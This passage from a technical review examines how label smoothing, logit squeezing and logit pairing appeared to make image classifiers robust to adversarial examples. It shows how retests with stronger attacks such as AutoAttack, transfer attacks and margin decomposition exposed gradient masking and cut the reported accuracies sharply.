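| 0.7 | 99.04% | 66.34% |

The best result, 83.60%, needed α = 0.95 and two million training iterations. It was about ten points below the 93.20% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network achieved under the same kind of attack. Shafahi and colleagues did not claim to beat adversarial training on MNIST.

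### Beating adversarial training on CIFAR-10

They did claim to beat it on CIFAR-10, where they trained a large network with very strong smoothing (α up to 0.95, which gives the true class 0.145 and each rival 0.095) or very strong squeezing (β = 10). They attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD from a random starting point with a budget of 8/255, using both the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss.

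| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, noise 20 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing (α = 0.95), noise 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The squeezed network in the first row beat adversarial training under both attacks and was more than five points more accurate on clean images. By Shafahi and colleagues' count, training it took about a quarter of the computation (160,000 iterations against the equivalent of 640,000). They also reported accuracies of up to about 73% against attacks computed on another network, compared with 64% for adversarial training.

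These results depend on the loss used in the attack, however. An attacker can try both losses and keep the better one, so each network should be judged by the lower of its two scores. By that measure, squeezing leads by about three points instead of almost seven, and smoothing falls five points behind. The smoothed network scored 13 points lower under the margin loss, while the adversarially trained one scored slightly higher. Fu and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two losses on their smoothed networks, but it is still risky to test other softened networks with only one loss.

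One result in their full tables looks like a symptom of masking listed by Athalye and colleagues, in which a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. A network with α = 0.9 and noise of 30 kept 33.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 2.04% under FGSM. The same network had almost exactly 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, under every transferred attack, so the run may have been faulty.

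On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues attacked a squeezed network only with cross-entropy PGD. Its accuracy fell from 37.08% at 7 steps to 26.00% at 200 steps, while the adversarially trained baseline fell from 20.08% to 16.50%. The squeezed network stayed ahead but lost about three times as many points. The baseline was also weak because it trained on two-step attacks, whereas the CIFAR-10 baseline trained on seven-step attacks.

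### Why their own stress tests did not settle the matter

Shafahi and colleagues knew about gradient masking and ran four checks for it. They ran all four on the squeezed CIFAR-10 network with noise of 30, not on the network that produced the headline figure of 52.55%.

They first allowed much larger perturbations, and accuracy fell to 14.48% at a budget of 50/255 and to zero at 255/255. This rules out one symptom that Athalye and colleagues list, an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. The attack could still miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

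They then repeated the cross-entropy attack from several random starting points. Accuracy fell from 52.3% with one start to 49.86% with nine, and had levelled off by then. The margin loss had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 49.73% from a single start, so the cross-entropy attack was still slightly weaker even with restarts. If the loss surface around each picture is flat, new starting points in the same flat region also do little to help the search.

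The number of steps mattered more. With the margin loss, accuracy fell from 49.73% after 20 steps to 45.33% after 40, 42.36% after 100, 41.58% after 400 and 40.94% after 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues described this drop of almost nine points as a slight decrease, but it took the network below the 45.84% that adversarial training kept under 20 steps. They acknowledged that the network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks, but still recommended it for its clean accuracy, short training time and results against one-step and transferred attacks.

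Even 40.94% may be well above the true robust accuracy. Accuracy was still falling slowly at 1,000 steps, and no attack combined many steps with many restarts. The evaluation also didn't combine results across attacks by counting an image as broken if any attack fooled it. Doing so would have given a lower figure if different attacks fooled different images.

As a last check, they plotted the cross-entropy loss for eight images along two random directions, each of which moves every pixel value up or down at random. The surfaces were smooth, which they took as a sign that the network did not mask its gradients.

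Random directions are a poor way to find adversarial perturbations. In the linear example with 3,072 gradient entries of size 0.01, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 30.72ε. Moving every value up or down by ε at random typically changes the margin by 0.01 × √3072 × ε, or about 0.55ε, which is about one fifty-fifth as much, because most of the contributions cancel. Plots along random directions will therefore show little change for many networks, including ones that are easy to attack.

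A second set of plots followed the direction of the loss gradient at the clean image, and the loss changed a lot in that direction. The gradient therefore contains some useful information, but the network could still have a steeper route to the decision boundary that the gradient at the clean image does not indicate.

### Smoothing alone, with more steps

In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) got a different result for smoothing without noise. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained only on clean images with smoothed labels had 41.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below 8/255. Adversarial training reached 46.1% but took roughly ten times as long.

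They then did what many studies of this kind left out and attacked the same networks with 1,000 steps.

| Training and data | Clean | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 49.4% | 41.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.2% |
| Smoothing, SVHN | 97.0% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 1.3% | not run |
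| Smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | not run |

Under a five-step attack on CIFAR-10, label smoothing and adversarial training look about equally robust, but by 1,000 steps smoothing has lost almost all of its robustness. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing gives only mild worst-case robustness and mostly makes adversarial examples harder to find. On SVHN and CIFAR-100 it hardly slowed the attack, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference between datasets.

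They also found that a tiny amount of smoothing, with 0.99 on the true class (α of about 0.011), raised accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD improved only gradually as the smoothing increased. The 1% change in the labels probably altered the loss surface close to the images, which is all that FGSM uses, rather than moving the decision boundaries much farther away.

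Their main proposal concerned adversarial training. They pointed out that the penalty in logit pairing contains logit squeezing. For a clean picture's logits a and the attacked picture's logits b,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

The first and last terms penalise the size of the logits, and only the middle term makes them alike. Adding squeezing alone to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave. Adding squeezing on top of pairing did not help.

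They then combined light smoothing, a separate pairing term and blended training images. This raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.3% to 51.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 68.5%. Unlike the gain from smoothing alone, this gain persisted at 1,000 steps, where accuracy was 51.1%. The lead over adversarial training shrank from nearly six points to 2.5 under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it. On a sample of 1,000 images, the combination reached 47.9% and adversarial training 45.4%.

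### Other ways to redistribute or bound the outputs

Standard label smoothing spreads the removed probability evenly over the classes. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) tested three alternatives. One gives all the removed probability to the class with the lowest logit, another gives it to the closest rival class, and a third spreads it over the wrong classes, with more for those with low logits. All of these methods penalize the gap between the true class's logit and some mixture of the others.

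Their best argument for a real gain is a problem simple enough to solve exactly, with two classes and input features drawn from normal distributions whose means depend on the class. A linear classifier has a known worst-case attack, so its robust accuracy can be computed exactly and gradient masking cannot occur. In their example, the most accurate classifier on clean data weights all the features equally. Smoothing with the lowest-logit rule gave larger weights to the more informative features and improved accuracy under attack, especially when α was small, in problems with 10 and 100 features. Softened labels can therefore improve robustness in principle. But a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the example leaves out the gradient masking that can arise in deep networks.

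The experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN used FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM that starts at the clean image, and two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Smoothed networks generally beat ordinary ones and often beat adversarially trained ones, but the adversarial training used only three attack steps and was left out for the largest CIFAR-10 network because it took too long. Accuracy under attack was also sometimes low. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the best smoothing result against FGSM with a budget of 0.05 was 16.0%, where random guessing gives 10%.

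Goibert and Dohmatob ran too few iterations of Carlini–Wagner, the strongest of the four attacks, on the larger CIFAR-10 network and the SVHN network. They write in a footnote that they did this because the attack was slow, and that more iterations would have broken the models, so the reported robustness to this attack is a result of stopping early.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, put the limit into the network. The obvious way is to pass each logit through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1. They showed that this fails, because training still pushes the inputs to that function towards infinity. Their replacement is

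g(z) = 2( zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)² ) − 1

where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It rises to a peak of about 1.2 at z ≈ 2.4 and then sinks back towards 1, with the mirror image for negative inputs. Since the largest output now occurs at a finite input, training has a finite target for both the outputs and the inputs.

To test the link between logit size and robustness, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with many strengths of smoothing, squeezing and bounding, and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, half the usual budget. Accuracy was close to zero for every network whose logit vectors had an average length above about seven. Small logits did not guarantee robustness, because networks whose logits were bounded by the hyperbolic tangent were still vulnerable when the inputs to that function were large. This agrees with the argument that rescaling logits alone does not improve robustness.

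In the experiment, large logits were associated with low accuracy under attack. This does not establish that small logits caused real robustness, because heavy smoothing or squeezing also makes PGD less effective, and the comparison used no other attack. Kanai and colleagues did use two gradient-free attacks in their main tests. They describe their function as comparable to the other penalties without adversarial training, and as equal or better with it.

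### Smoothed labels for detecting malware

Recent work has mostly shifted to using softened labels within adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, finds ordinary smoothing inadequate for hard training examples and smooths each one in proportion to its difficulty. In *DeepTrust*, however, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) tested smoothed labels on their own as part of a system for detecting malicious Android apps.

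Unlike uniform smoothing, the method makes each training label a mixture of the true label, with weight 1 − λ, and the probability given by a random forest (a large set of decision trees), with weight λ. Each input is a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features of an app, and the attacker may change 25, 50 or 100 of them. The attack is a genetic search that uses no gradients. It keeps and recombines the changes that most lower the detector's confidence score.

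| Network | Malware caught, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% | 0.38% |
| λ = 0.2 | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 0.46% |
| λ = 0.4 | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 0.78% |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that small values of λ (0.1 and 0.2) improved robustness and high values reduced it. The gain at λ = 0.2 is largest with 25 changes and shrinks to 7 of the 1,250 malicious test apps with 100. The smoothed networks also flagged more harmless apps, so some of the extra detections could come from a greater tendency to label any app as malware. Comparing the networks at an equal false-alarm rate would have settled this.

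The search depended on confidence scores and ran for a limited number of rounds. They did not test whether a longer or gradient-based search would have removed the gain. The system that won their competition combined adversarial training with λ = 0.5, which was not the value that worked best on its own.

### What a fixed attack can establish

A fixed attack can show that a defence fails. The smoothed MNIST networks had 0.00% accuracy under attack and the smoothed CIFAR-10 network had 7.2%, which rules out smoothing alone as a substitute for adversarial training.

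We can conclude much less from comparing two high scores. Each measured accuracy is the true robust accuracy plus the share of pictures on which the attack missed an existing adversarial example, so a difference between two networks can come from either part. If the second part were similar for all networks, the ranking would still hold, but in Summers and Dinneen's tests it varied widely. Going from 20 to 1,000 attack steps lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.1 points and the smoothed network's by 27.2. The lead that Shafahi and colleagues reported for squeezing, 6.7 points under the cross-entropy attack, is much smaller than that difference.

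A fixed-attack experiment does measure how much computation an attack takes. If a softened network survives 20 steps but fails at 1,000, the attacker needs 50 times as much computation per image. This might matter to someone who attacks millions of images with little computation for each, but it is little protection against an attacker who cares about a single image.

Running an attack for longer can show that it has stopped improving, but not that it has found every adversarial example. Summers and Dinneen's combined method had 51.0% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD and 51.1% against 1,000. Its accuracy under SPSA was only 47.9%, so they concluded that the network was probably masking its gradients in a way that PGD could not detect.

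## Retests with more steps, restarts, better starting points and other losses

### Searching harder against squeezing and pairing

Kannan and colleagues tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing mainly with PGD's default settings. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, checked how much the results depended on those settings. The original networks for these two methods had not been released, so they trained their own with the same recipe, including the Gaussian noise. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, picked a strong one, and ran the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points.

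The table gives their results on 1,000 MNIST test images with the usual budget of 0.3. The small steps are 0.01 and the large ones about 0.2, so three or four large steps can cross the permitted range. "Half" means that half the images in each training batch were clean.

| Training | SPSA | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
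| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training, half | 92.7% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial training, half, with adversarial pairing | 95.1% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

Using more and larger attack steps lowered the squeezed network's accuracy by 31.6 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34. Together, the same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 7.2 points.

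The restarts matter because some pictures have adversarial examples that very few starting points lead to. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual pictures on the clean-pairing network. For some pictures, only a few runs reached a loss above −log 0.1, about 2.3. Above that level the network must be wrong, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the nine other classes must have a higher one. Mądry and colleagues had seen tightly clustered losses in the same kind of experiment on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but that pattern did not hold for the clean-pairing network.

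This also shows that a few restarts are weak evidence of robustness. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, nine starts find one less than 1% of the time, and 10,000 starts find one 99.995% of the time. Shafahi and colleagues saw accuracy level off by nine starts, but accuracy can level off there and still fall much further with thousands more.

SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, missed most of the drop in accuracy on MNIST, finding about a quarter of it for squeezing. On CIFAR-10 it found about half of the drop for squeezing and nearly all of it for clean pairing. SPSA was also stronger than the default PGD attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 92.9% compared with 95.2% for PGD. A gradient-free attack can therefore outperform a gradient-based one simply because the gradient-based attack has poor settings, even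 on a network whose robustness is mostly real.

On CIFAR-10 the budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, which is why all the figures are low.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial pairing, clean pictures in the main loss | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
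| Adversarial training, half | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Under the 10-step attack, squeezing looks like the best defence in the table. Under the strongest attack it is nearly the worst. (This is not a retest of the squeezed network of Shafahi and colleagues, which was much larger and faced half the budget.)

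### What adversarial pairing kept

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the methods that use no adversarial examples, but its gain depended on the rest of the training. In the third row of the CIFAR-10 table, the classification loss used only clean images, and attacked images entered the training only through the pairing penalty. That network scored 3.4 points higher than the better adversarially trained network. Pairing also helped networks trained on half clean and half attacked images, by 1.7 points on MNIST and 4.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

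When the main loss included only attacked pictures, the gain from pairing vanished. Accuracy under attack changed by −2.3 points on MNIST, −0.3 on CIFAR-10 and +0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, where pairing also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The pairing penalty plausibly makes up in part for adversarial examples missing from the main loss, and so adds little when they are all there. With 1,000 test pictures, the sampling error of each figure is up to about one point, so the earlier MNIST gain could be chance. The gains of three or four points are harder to attribute to chance, but Mosbach and colleagues left open whether they reflect real robustness or a further distortion of the loss surface.

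The best-known claim for pairing was 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had published with their code. Raising the number of PGD steps in the published evaluation code from the default 20 to 100 already cut accuracy a lot. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own PGD attack until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At 16/255, the budget of the original claim, the network classified 0.6% of pictures correctly under attacks aimed at a random wrong class, and it put 98.6% in the class the attacker had chosen. Accuracy was 0.1% when the attack could aim for any wrong class.

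Around some test images, the paired network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the attack's gradient descent needed more steps to converge. But at 16/255 the attack reduced both networks to roughly zero accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training method. The published version of logit pairing kept the ordinary loss on clean images and generated its adversarial examples with attacks aimed at particular wrong classes. Both choices depart from the objective of Mądry and colleagues. An attack aimed at one class doesn't search for the perturbation that increases the training loss most.

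Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore applies only to the released network, and no one has directly checked the original 27.9%. In a separate test that supports the refutation, Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%.

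### From 75% to 0.15% with smoothed labels alone

Fu and colleagues ran the fullest set of attacks on a network with label smoothing and no other defence. They first used 20 steps of PGD to attack copies of a large CIFAR-10 network (WideResNet-34-10) trained with different smoothing factors. The copies seemed robust only above α = 0.3 and most robust at α = 0.9, so Fu and colleagues used 0.9 in their other experiments. Smoothing also seemed to work on other datasets, raising accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 34.23% on CIFAR-100 and accuracy under FGSM from 0% to 99.03% for a small MNIST network. The MNIST result is very weak evidence of robustness, because FGSM takes only one step and 40 steps of PGD had reduced the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed MNIST networks to zero.

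| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Steps | Restarts | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 1 | none | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 10 | none | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 20 | none | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 40 | none | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, margin loss | 20 | none | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Multi-targeted | 20 | 18 | 25.02% | 50.34% |
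| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Diversified starting points | 20 | 20 | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Fu and colleagues report the 6.86% under the name AutoAttack, but they ran only one of its four components, the one that uses cross-entropy.

Increasing the attack from 10 to 20 steps raised the smoothed network's accuracy by almost 11 points, although more steps should never help the defender. Each step was also half as long, which probably left the search stuck near the original image. The choice of attack had little effect on the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell by about eight points from the weakest attack to the strongest.

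The last three attacks in the table search differently. The multi-targeted attack aims at a different rival class in each run, so it does not depend on which rival has the largest logit at the start. Auto-PGD sets its step sizes automatically, beginning with very large ones. The attack with diversified starting points uses the first two steps of each run to move the picture in a direction that changes a randomly weighted sum of the logits, then searches for an error. An ordinary random start barely changes the logits, because most of the pixel changes cancel out. Diversified starts differ in the network's outputs, so they are much more likely to land outside a flat region.

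The attack with diversified starts took about 400 steps per image, while the 10,000 restarts of Mosbach and colleagues took two million. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that well-chosen starting points help far more than a large number of random ones.

The starting point also mattered in a test with the original Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the margin loss. It differs from PGD with a margin loss, which many papers call by the same name, in that it follows the gradient itself instead of its signs and can start anywhere, even far outside the budget. Fu and colleagues ran it with the perturbation measured by straight-line distance and a limit of 140/255. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the attack started from the original picture, but 8.49% when it started from a black image.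 The adversarially trained network kept 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively. Fu and colleagues kept c at 0.1 throughout, although they note that the attack needs tuning, so all four numbers may be too high.

They also wrote their own attack, which replaces each pixel with an unbounded variable so that no step can leave the budget. Larger steps again helped against the smoothed network. Its accuracy was still falling as the number of steps rose towards 500, long after the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks had levelled off.

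Their transfer test is the most direct evidence that smoothing does not remove adversarial examples. They computed perturbations on an ordinary network trained with hard labels and applied them to the smoothed network.

| Attack computed on an ordinary network | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% |

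So 20 steps along the smoothed network's own gradients left it with 74.83%, while perturbations made for a different network left it with 8.15%. The adversarial examples of the ordinary network mostly still work, and the smoothed network's gradients just don't lead to them. (One entry elsewhere in the same test looks off: another adversarially trained network scores 88.63% under transferred PGD, above its clean accuracy of 84.92%, so the test may have left out pictures that the networks got wrong to begin with.)

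Fu and colleagues conclude that smoothing brings no real or stable robustness, but still recommend it where someone needs a low level of defence quickly and with little computation. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their own transfer test. In that test, an attacker who trains an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and runs standard PGD on it can fool the smoothed network more than nine times out of ten without access to the smoothed network.

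### AutoAttack and a loss that ignores the scale of the logits

After the failures of 2018, Croce and Hein blamed a lack of variety in the attacks and settings that needed hand-tuning. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss, for 100 steps against each of nine rival classes.
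- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within a budget, again against nine rivals.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries of the network's scores and no gradients.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The search therefore covers a wide area before narrowing, and users don't have to choose a step size for each new defence.

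The difference of logits ratio loss is

DLR = −( z_y − largest rival logit ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, this loss is −2/3. Dividing the logits by ten gives −0.2/0.3, which is still −2/3, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. After the attack that moved the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the loss is 0.25. As with the margin loss, a positive value means that the network is wrong.

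Scale invariance protects the attack from saturation, but softened networks rarely saturate. For them, another property of the formula may matter more. Suppose label smoothing has left all the rivals tied. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and differentiating the ratio gives

∇ₓDLR = ( ∇ₓz₂ − ∇ₓz₃ ) / ( z_y − z₃ )

where z₂ and z₃ are the second- and third-largest logits. The true class's gradient has cancelled out. Cross-entropy at the same point does nearly the opposite and pushes down the true class without favouring any rival. The ratio loss begins by breaking the tie and lifting one rival above the others. The targeted version in AutoAttack, which uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator, behaves the same way.

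Croce and Hein tested four networks trained with both adversarial examples and smoothed labels. The table includes three of them and, for comparison, a standard adversarially trained network.

| Training | Accuracy its authors reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
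| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

All three smoothed networks appeared to beat standard adversarial training by more than 13 points but turned out to be less robust. The cross-entropy attack overestimated robustness only slightly for the standard network, but by 28 to 43 points for the smoothed ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was barely stronger than the cross-entropy attack on the smoothed networks, so bad gradients are not the only problem.

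These numbers also limit what we can conclude from the 6.86% reported by Fu and colleagues. The same component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, removed almost all the robustness of networks trained with smoothing alone but very little from networks trained with both smoothing and adversarial training.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation for failures of this kind. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts:

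∇ₓ( z_max − z_y ) = ∇ₓz_max − ∇ₓz_y

where z_max is the largest rival logit. If one part is much larger than the other and they point in different directions, the attack follows the larger one, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Their toy case has a single input, starting at 0, that the attacker may move by up to 2 either way. Lowering the true class's logit dominates the gradient and pulls the search to +2, where the answer is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, and the rival's gradient alone would have led there.

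Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance on the pixels where the two parts of the margin's gradient, one from the rival's logit and one from the true class's, have opposite signs. They sum the size of the gradient separately over the pixels where the rival's part is larger and those where the true class's part is larger, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. Networks with smoothed labels had high ratios. The team suggests that this is because smoothing pushes the rivals towards equal logits, which shrinks their gradients. On the adversarial interpolation network, the margin was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit, yet the attack could succeed by moving the other way, which raises that logit.

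For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the margin decomposition attack only raises the largest rival logit in one run and only lowers the true class's logit in the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it uses the full margin. Both stages start with a step size of 2ε and gradually reduce it.

The cleanest test of smoothing in their work compares one architecture, also used by Fu and colleagues, with and without a smoothing parameter of 0.5.

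| Training on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

In adversarial training, smoothing at this strength raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.2 points under the stronger attack, so the entire apparent gain was illusory.

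Fu and colleagues think imbalanced gradients are too broad an explanation for the networks they tested. They have a point about ordinary training with heavy smoothing, where starting points and large steps were enough to strengthen the attack without splitting the loss. Imbalanced gradients are a better explanation for networks that combine smoothing with adversarial training.

Networks with imbalanced gradients can pass the usual checks for gradient masking. Ma and colleagues ran Athalye and colleagues' tests on four networks, three of which used smoothed labels. PGD beat FGSM, and attacks with an unlimited budget succeeded on every picture. Attacks transferred from an ordinary network had little effect. SPSA was weaker than PGD, even with 8,192 samples per gradient estimate, and 100,000 random guesses per picture found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Yet PGD had overestimated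 the accuracy of the three networks with smoothed labels by 22 to 28 points. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage loss, its success rate on the adversarial interpolation network rose from 24.8% to 40.3%, so the ordinary loss had hindered the gradient-free search too.

Some evaluators still rely on this check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) infers that most of its models do not mask their gradients because SPSA, with only 16 or 32 samples per estimate, is a weaker attack on them than PGD. The inference may be right for those models, which don't involve label smoothing. But a weak SPSA attack would also do worse than PGD on a network whose measured robustness is 20 points too high.

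### Which changes remove the most accuracy

The next table ranks the changes by how many points each one lowers accuracy from its level under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy. The left column shows results for the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues, which started at 74.83%, and the right column shows results for the adversarial interpolation network, which started at about 73%.

| Change to the attack | Smoothed labels, ordinary training | Smoothed labels, adversarial interpolation |
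|---|---|---|
| Diversified starting points with restarts | 74.7 | 22.2 |
| Automatic step size, same loss | 68.0 | 1.7 |
| Each rival class in turn, small steps | 49.8 | 6.8 |
| Margin loss in place of cross-entropy | 0.7 | none |
| Each rival class in turn, ratio loss, automatic step size | not run | 35.5 |
| Margin decomposition | not run | 28.0 |
| 100 random restarts of 400 steps | not run | 1.8 |

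For the network without adversarial training, the order agrees with the ranking that Fu and colleagues give, in which the starting point matters most, then the step size, then the loss. For the network that also trained on adversarial examples, most of the attack's improvement comes from the choice of loss and target, and random restarts barely help. Adversarial training presumably removes the narrow flat region that a large step or a new start can escape, and leaves a gradient that points the wrong way over a wide area.

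Most rows change more than one part of the attack. The attack with diversified starts also had 20 restarts. Only the Carlini–Wagner test changed the starting point alone, which lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 29.3 points. On adversarial interpolation, a targeted attack with steps of 0.8/255 left 66.30% accuracy, while the targeted ratio loss and the targeted form of margin decomposition, which both use very large first steps, each left about 37.5%. Large steps with plain cross-entropy had almost no effect on the same network, so the larger drop required both large steps and a targeted loss.

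This is a good reason to prefer an ensemble to any single improved attack. Ma and colleagues combined margin decomposition, FAB and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and their results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.4 points on all 17 networks they tested. Running all of AutoAttack, which has been available since 2020, would therefore have exposed nearly every inflated figure in this section.

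Recent work has mostly stopped testing smoothing or pairing on their own, but the same failures appear elsewhere. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found a network on which Auto-PGD sometimes did worse with a larger budget, which means that the search failed. A modified ratio loss overcame the zero gradients of the ballot classifiers. The standard ratio loss uses the third-largest logit, so it could not have worked on these classifiers, which have only two classes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, reports that some training settings cause masking in TRADES and make its robustness look too high. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that, much like adversarial logit pairing, penalises the difference between a network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. The synthesis also finds that no single test procedure yet covers every kind of system.

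### What a retest leaves as a bound

An adversarial example counts against a network however many settings the attacker tried before finding it. The accuracies of 0.15% for label smoothing, 0.6% for the released ImageNet network and 5.0% for squeezing on MNIST therefore show that those networks are not robust at those budgets. Other networks trained with the same methods could in principle be robust, but none has yet held up against a strong attack.

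The figures that stayed high are still only upper bounds. They include 88.0% for adversarial training on MNIST, AutoAttack's 36.45% for adversarial interpolation, and 10.7% for adversarial pairing on CIFAR-10. The 3.4-point lead of pairing is therefore a difference between two upper bounds.

Attacks only give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, so a proven lower bound is needed to show how close that figure is to the true value. Croce and Hein report both for an MNIST network trained in a way that made such proofs possible. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and its true robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, which leaves an uncertainty of less than one percentage point. None of the softened networks in these retests has such a guarantee.

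## Attacks that use another model or no gradient at all

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A white-box attacker has the network's parameters but can also ignore them, and use only the network's scores or attack a different network and reuse the result. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best attack of any other kind. If an attack that ignores the defended network's gradients beats one that follows them, the gradient-based attack must have missed adversarial examples within its budget. Athalye and colleagues list such a result among the symptoms of masking.

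The smoothed network of Fu and colleagues kept 74.83% accuracy against PGD on its own gradients, but only 8.15% against PGD perturbations made for an ordinary network. At least 66.68% of the test pictures, the difference between the two, therefore had an adversarial example that PGD on the network's own gradients missed.

A small gap may only mean that the gradient-based attack was poorly tuned. This happened on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues, where SPSA beat default PGD. Gradient masking becomes the better explanation when the gap is large or remains after careful tuning of PGD.

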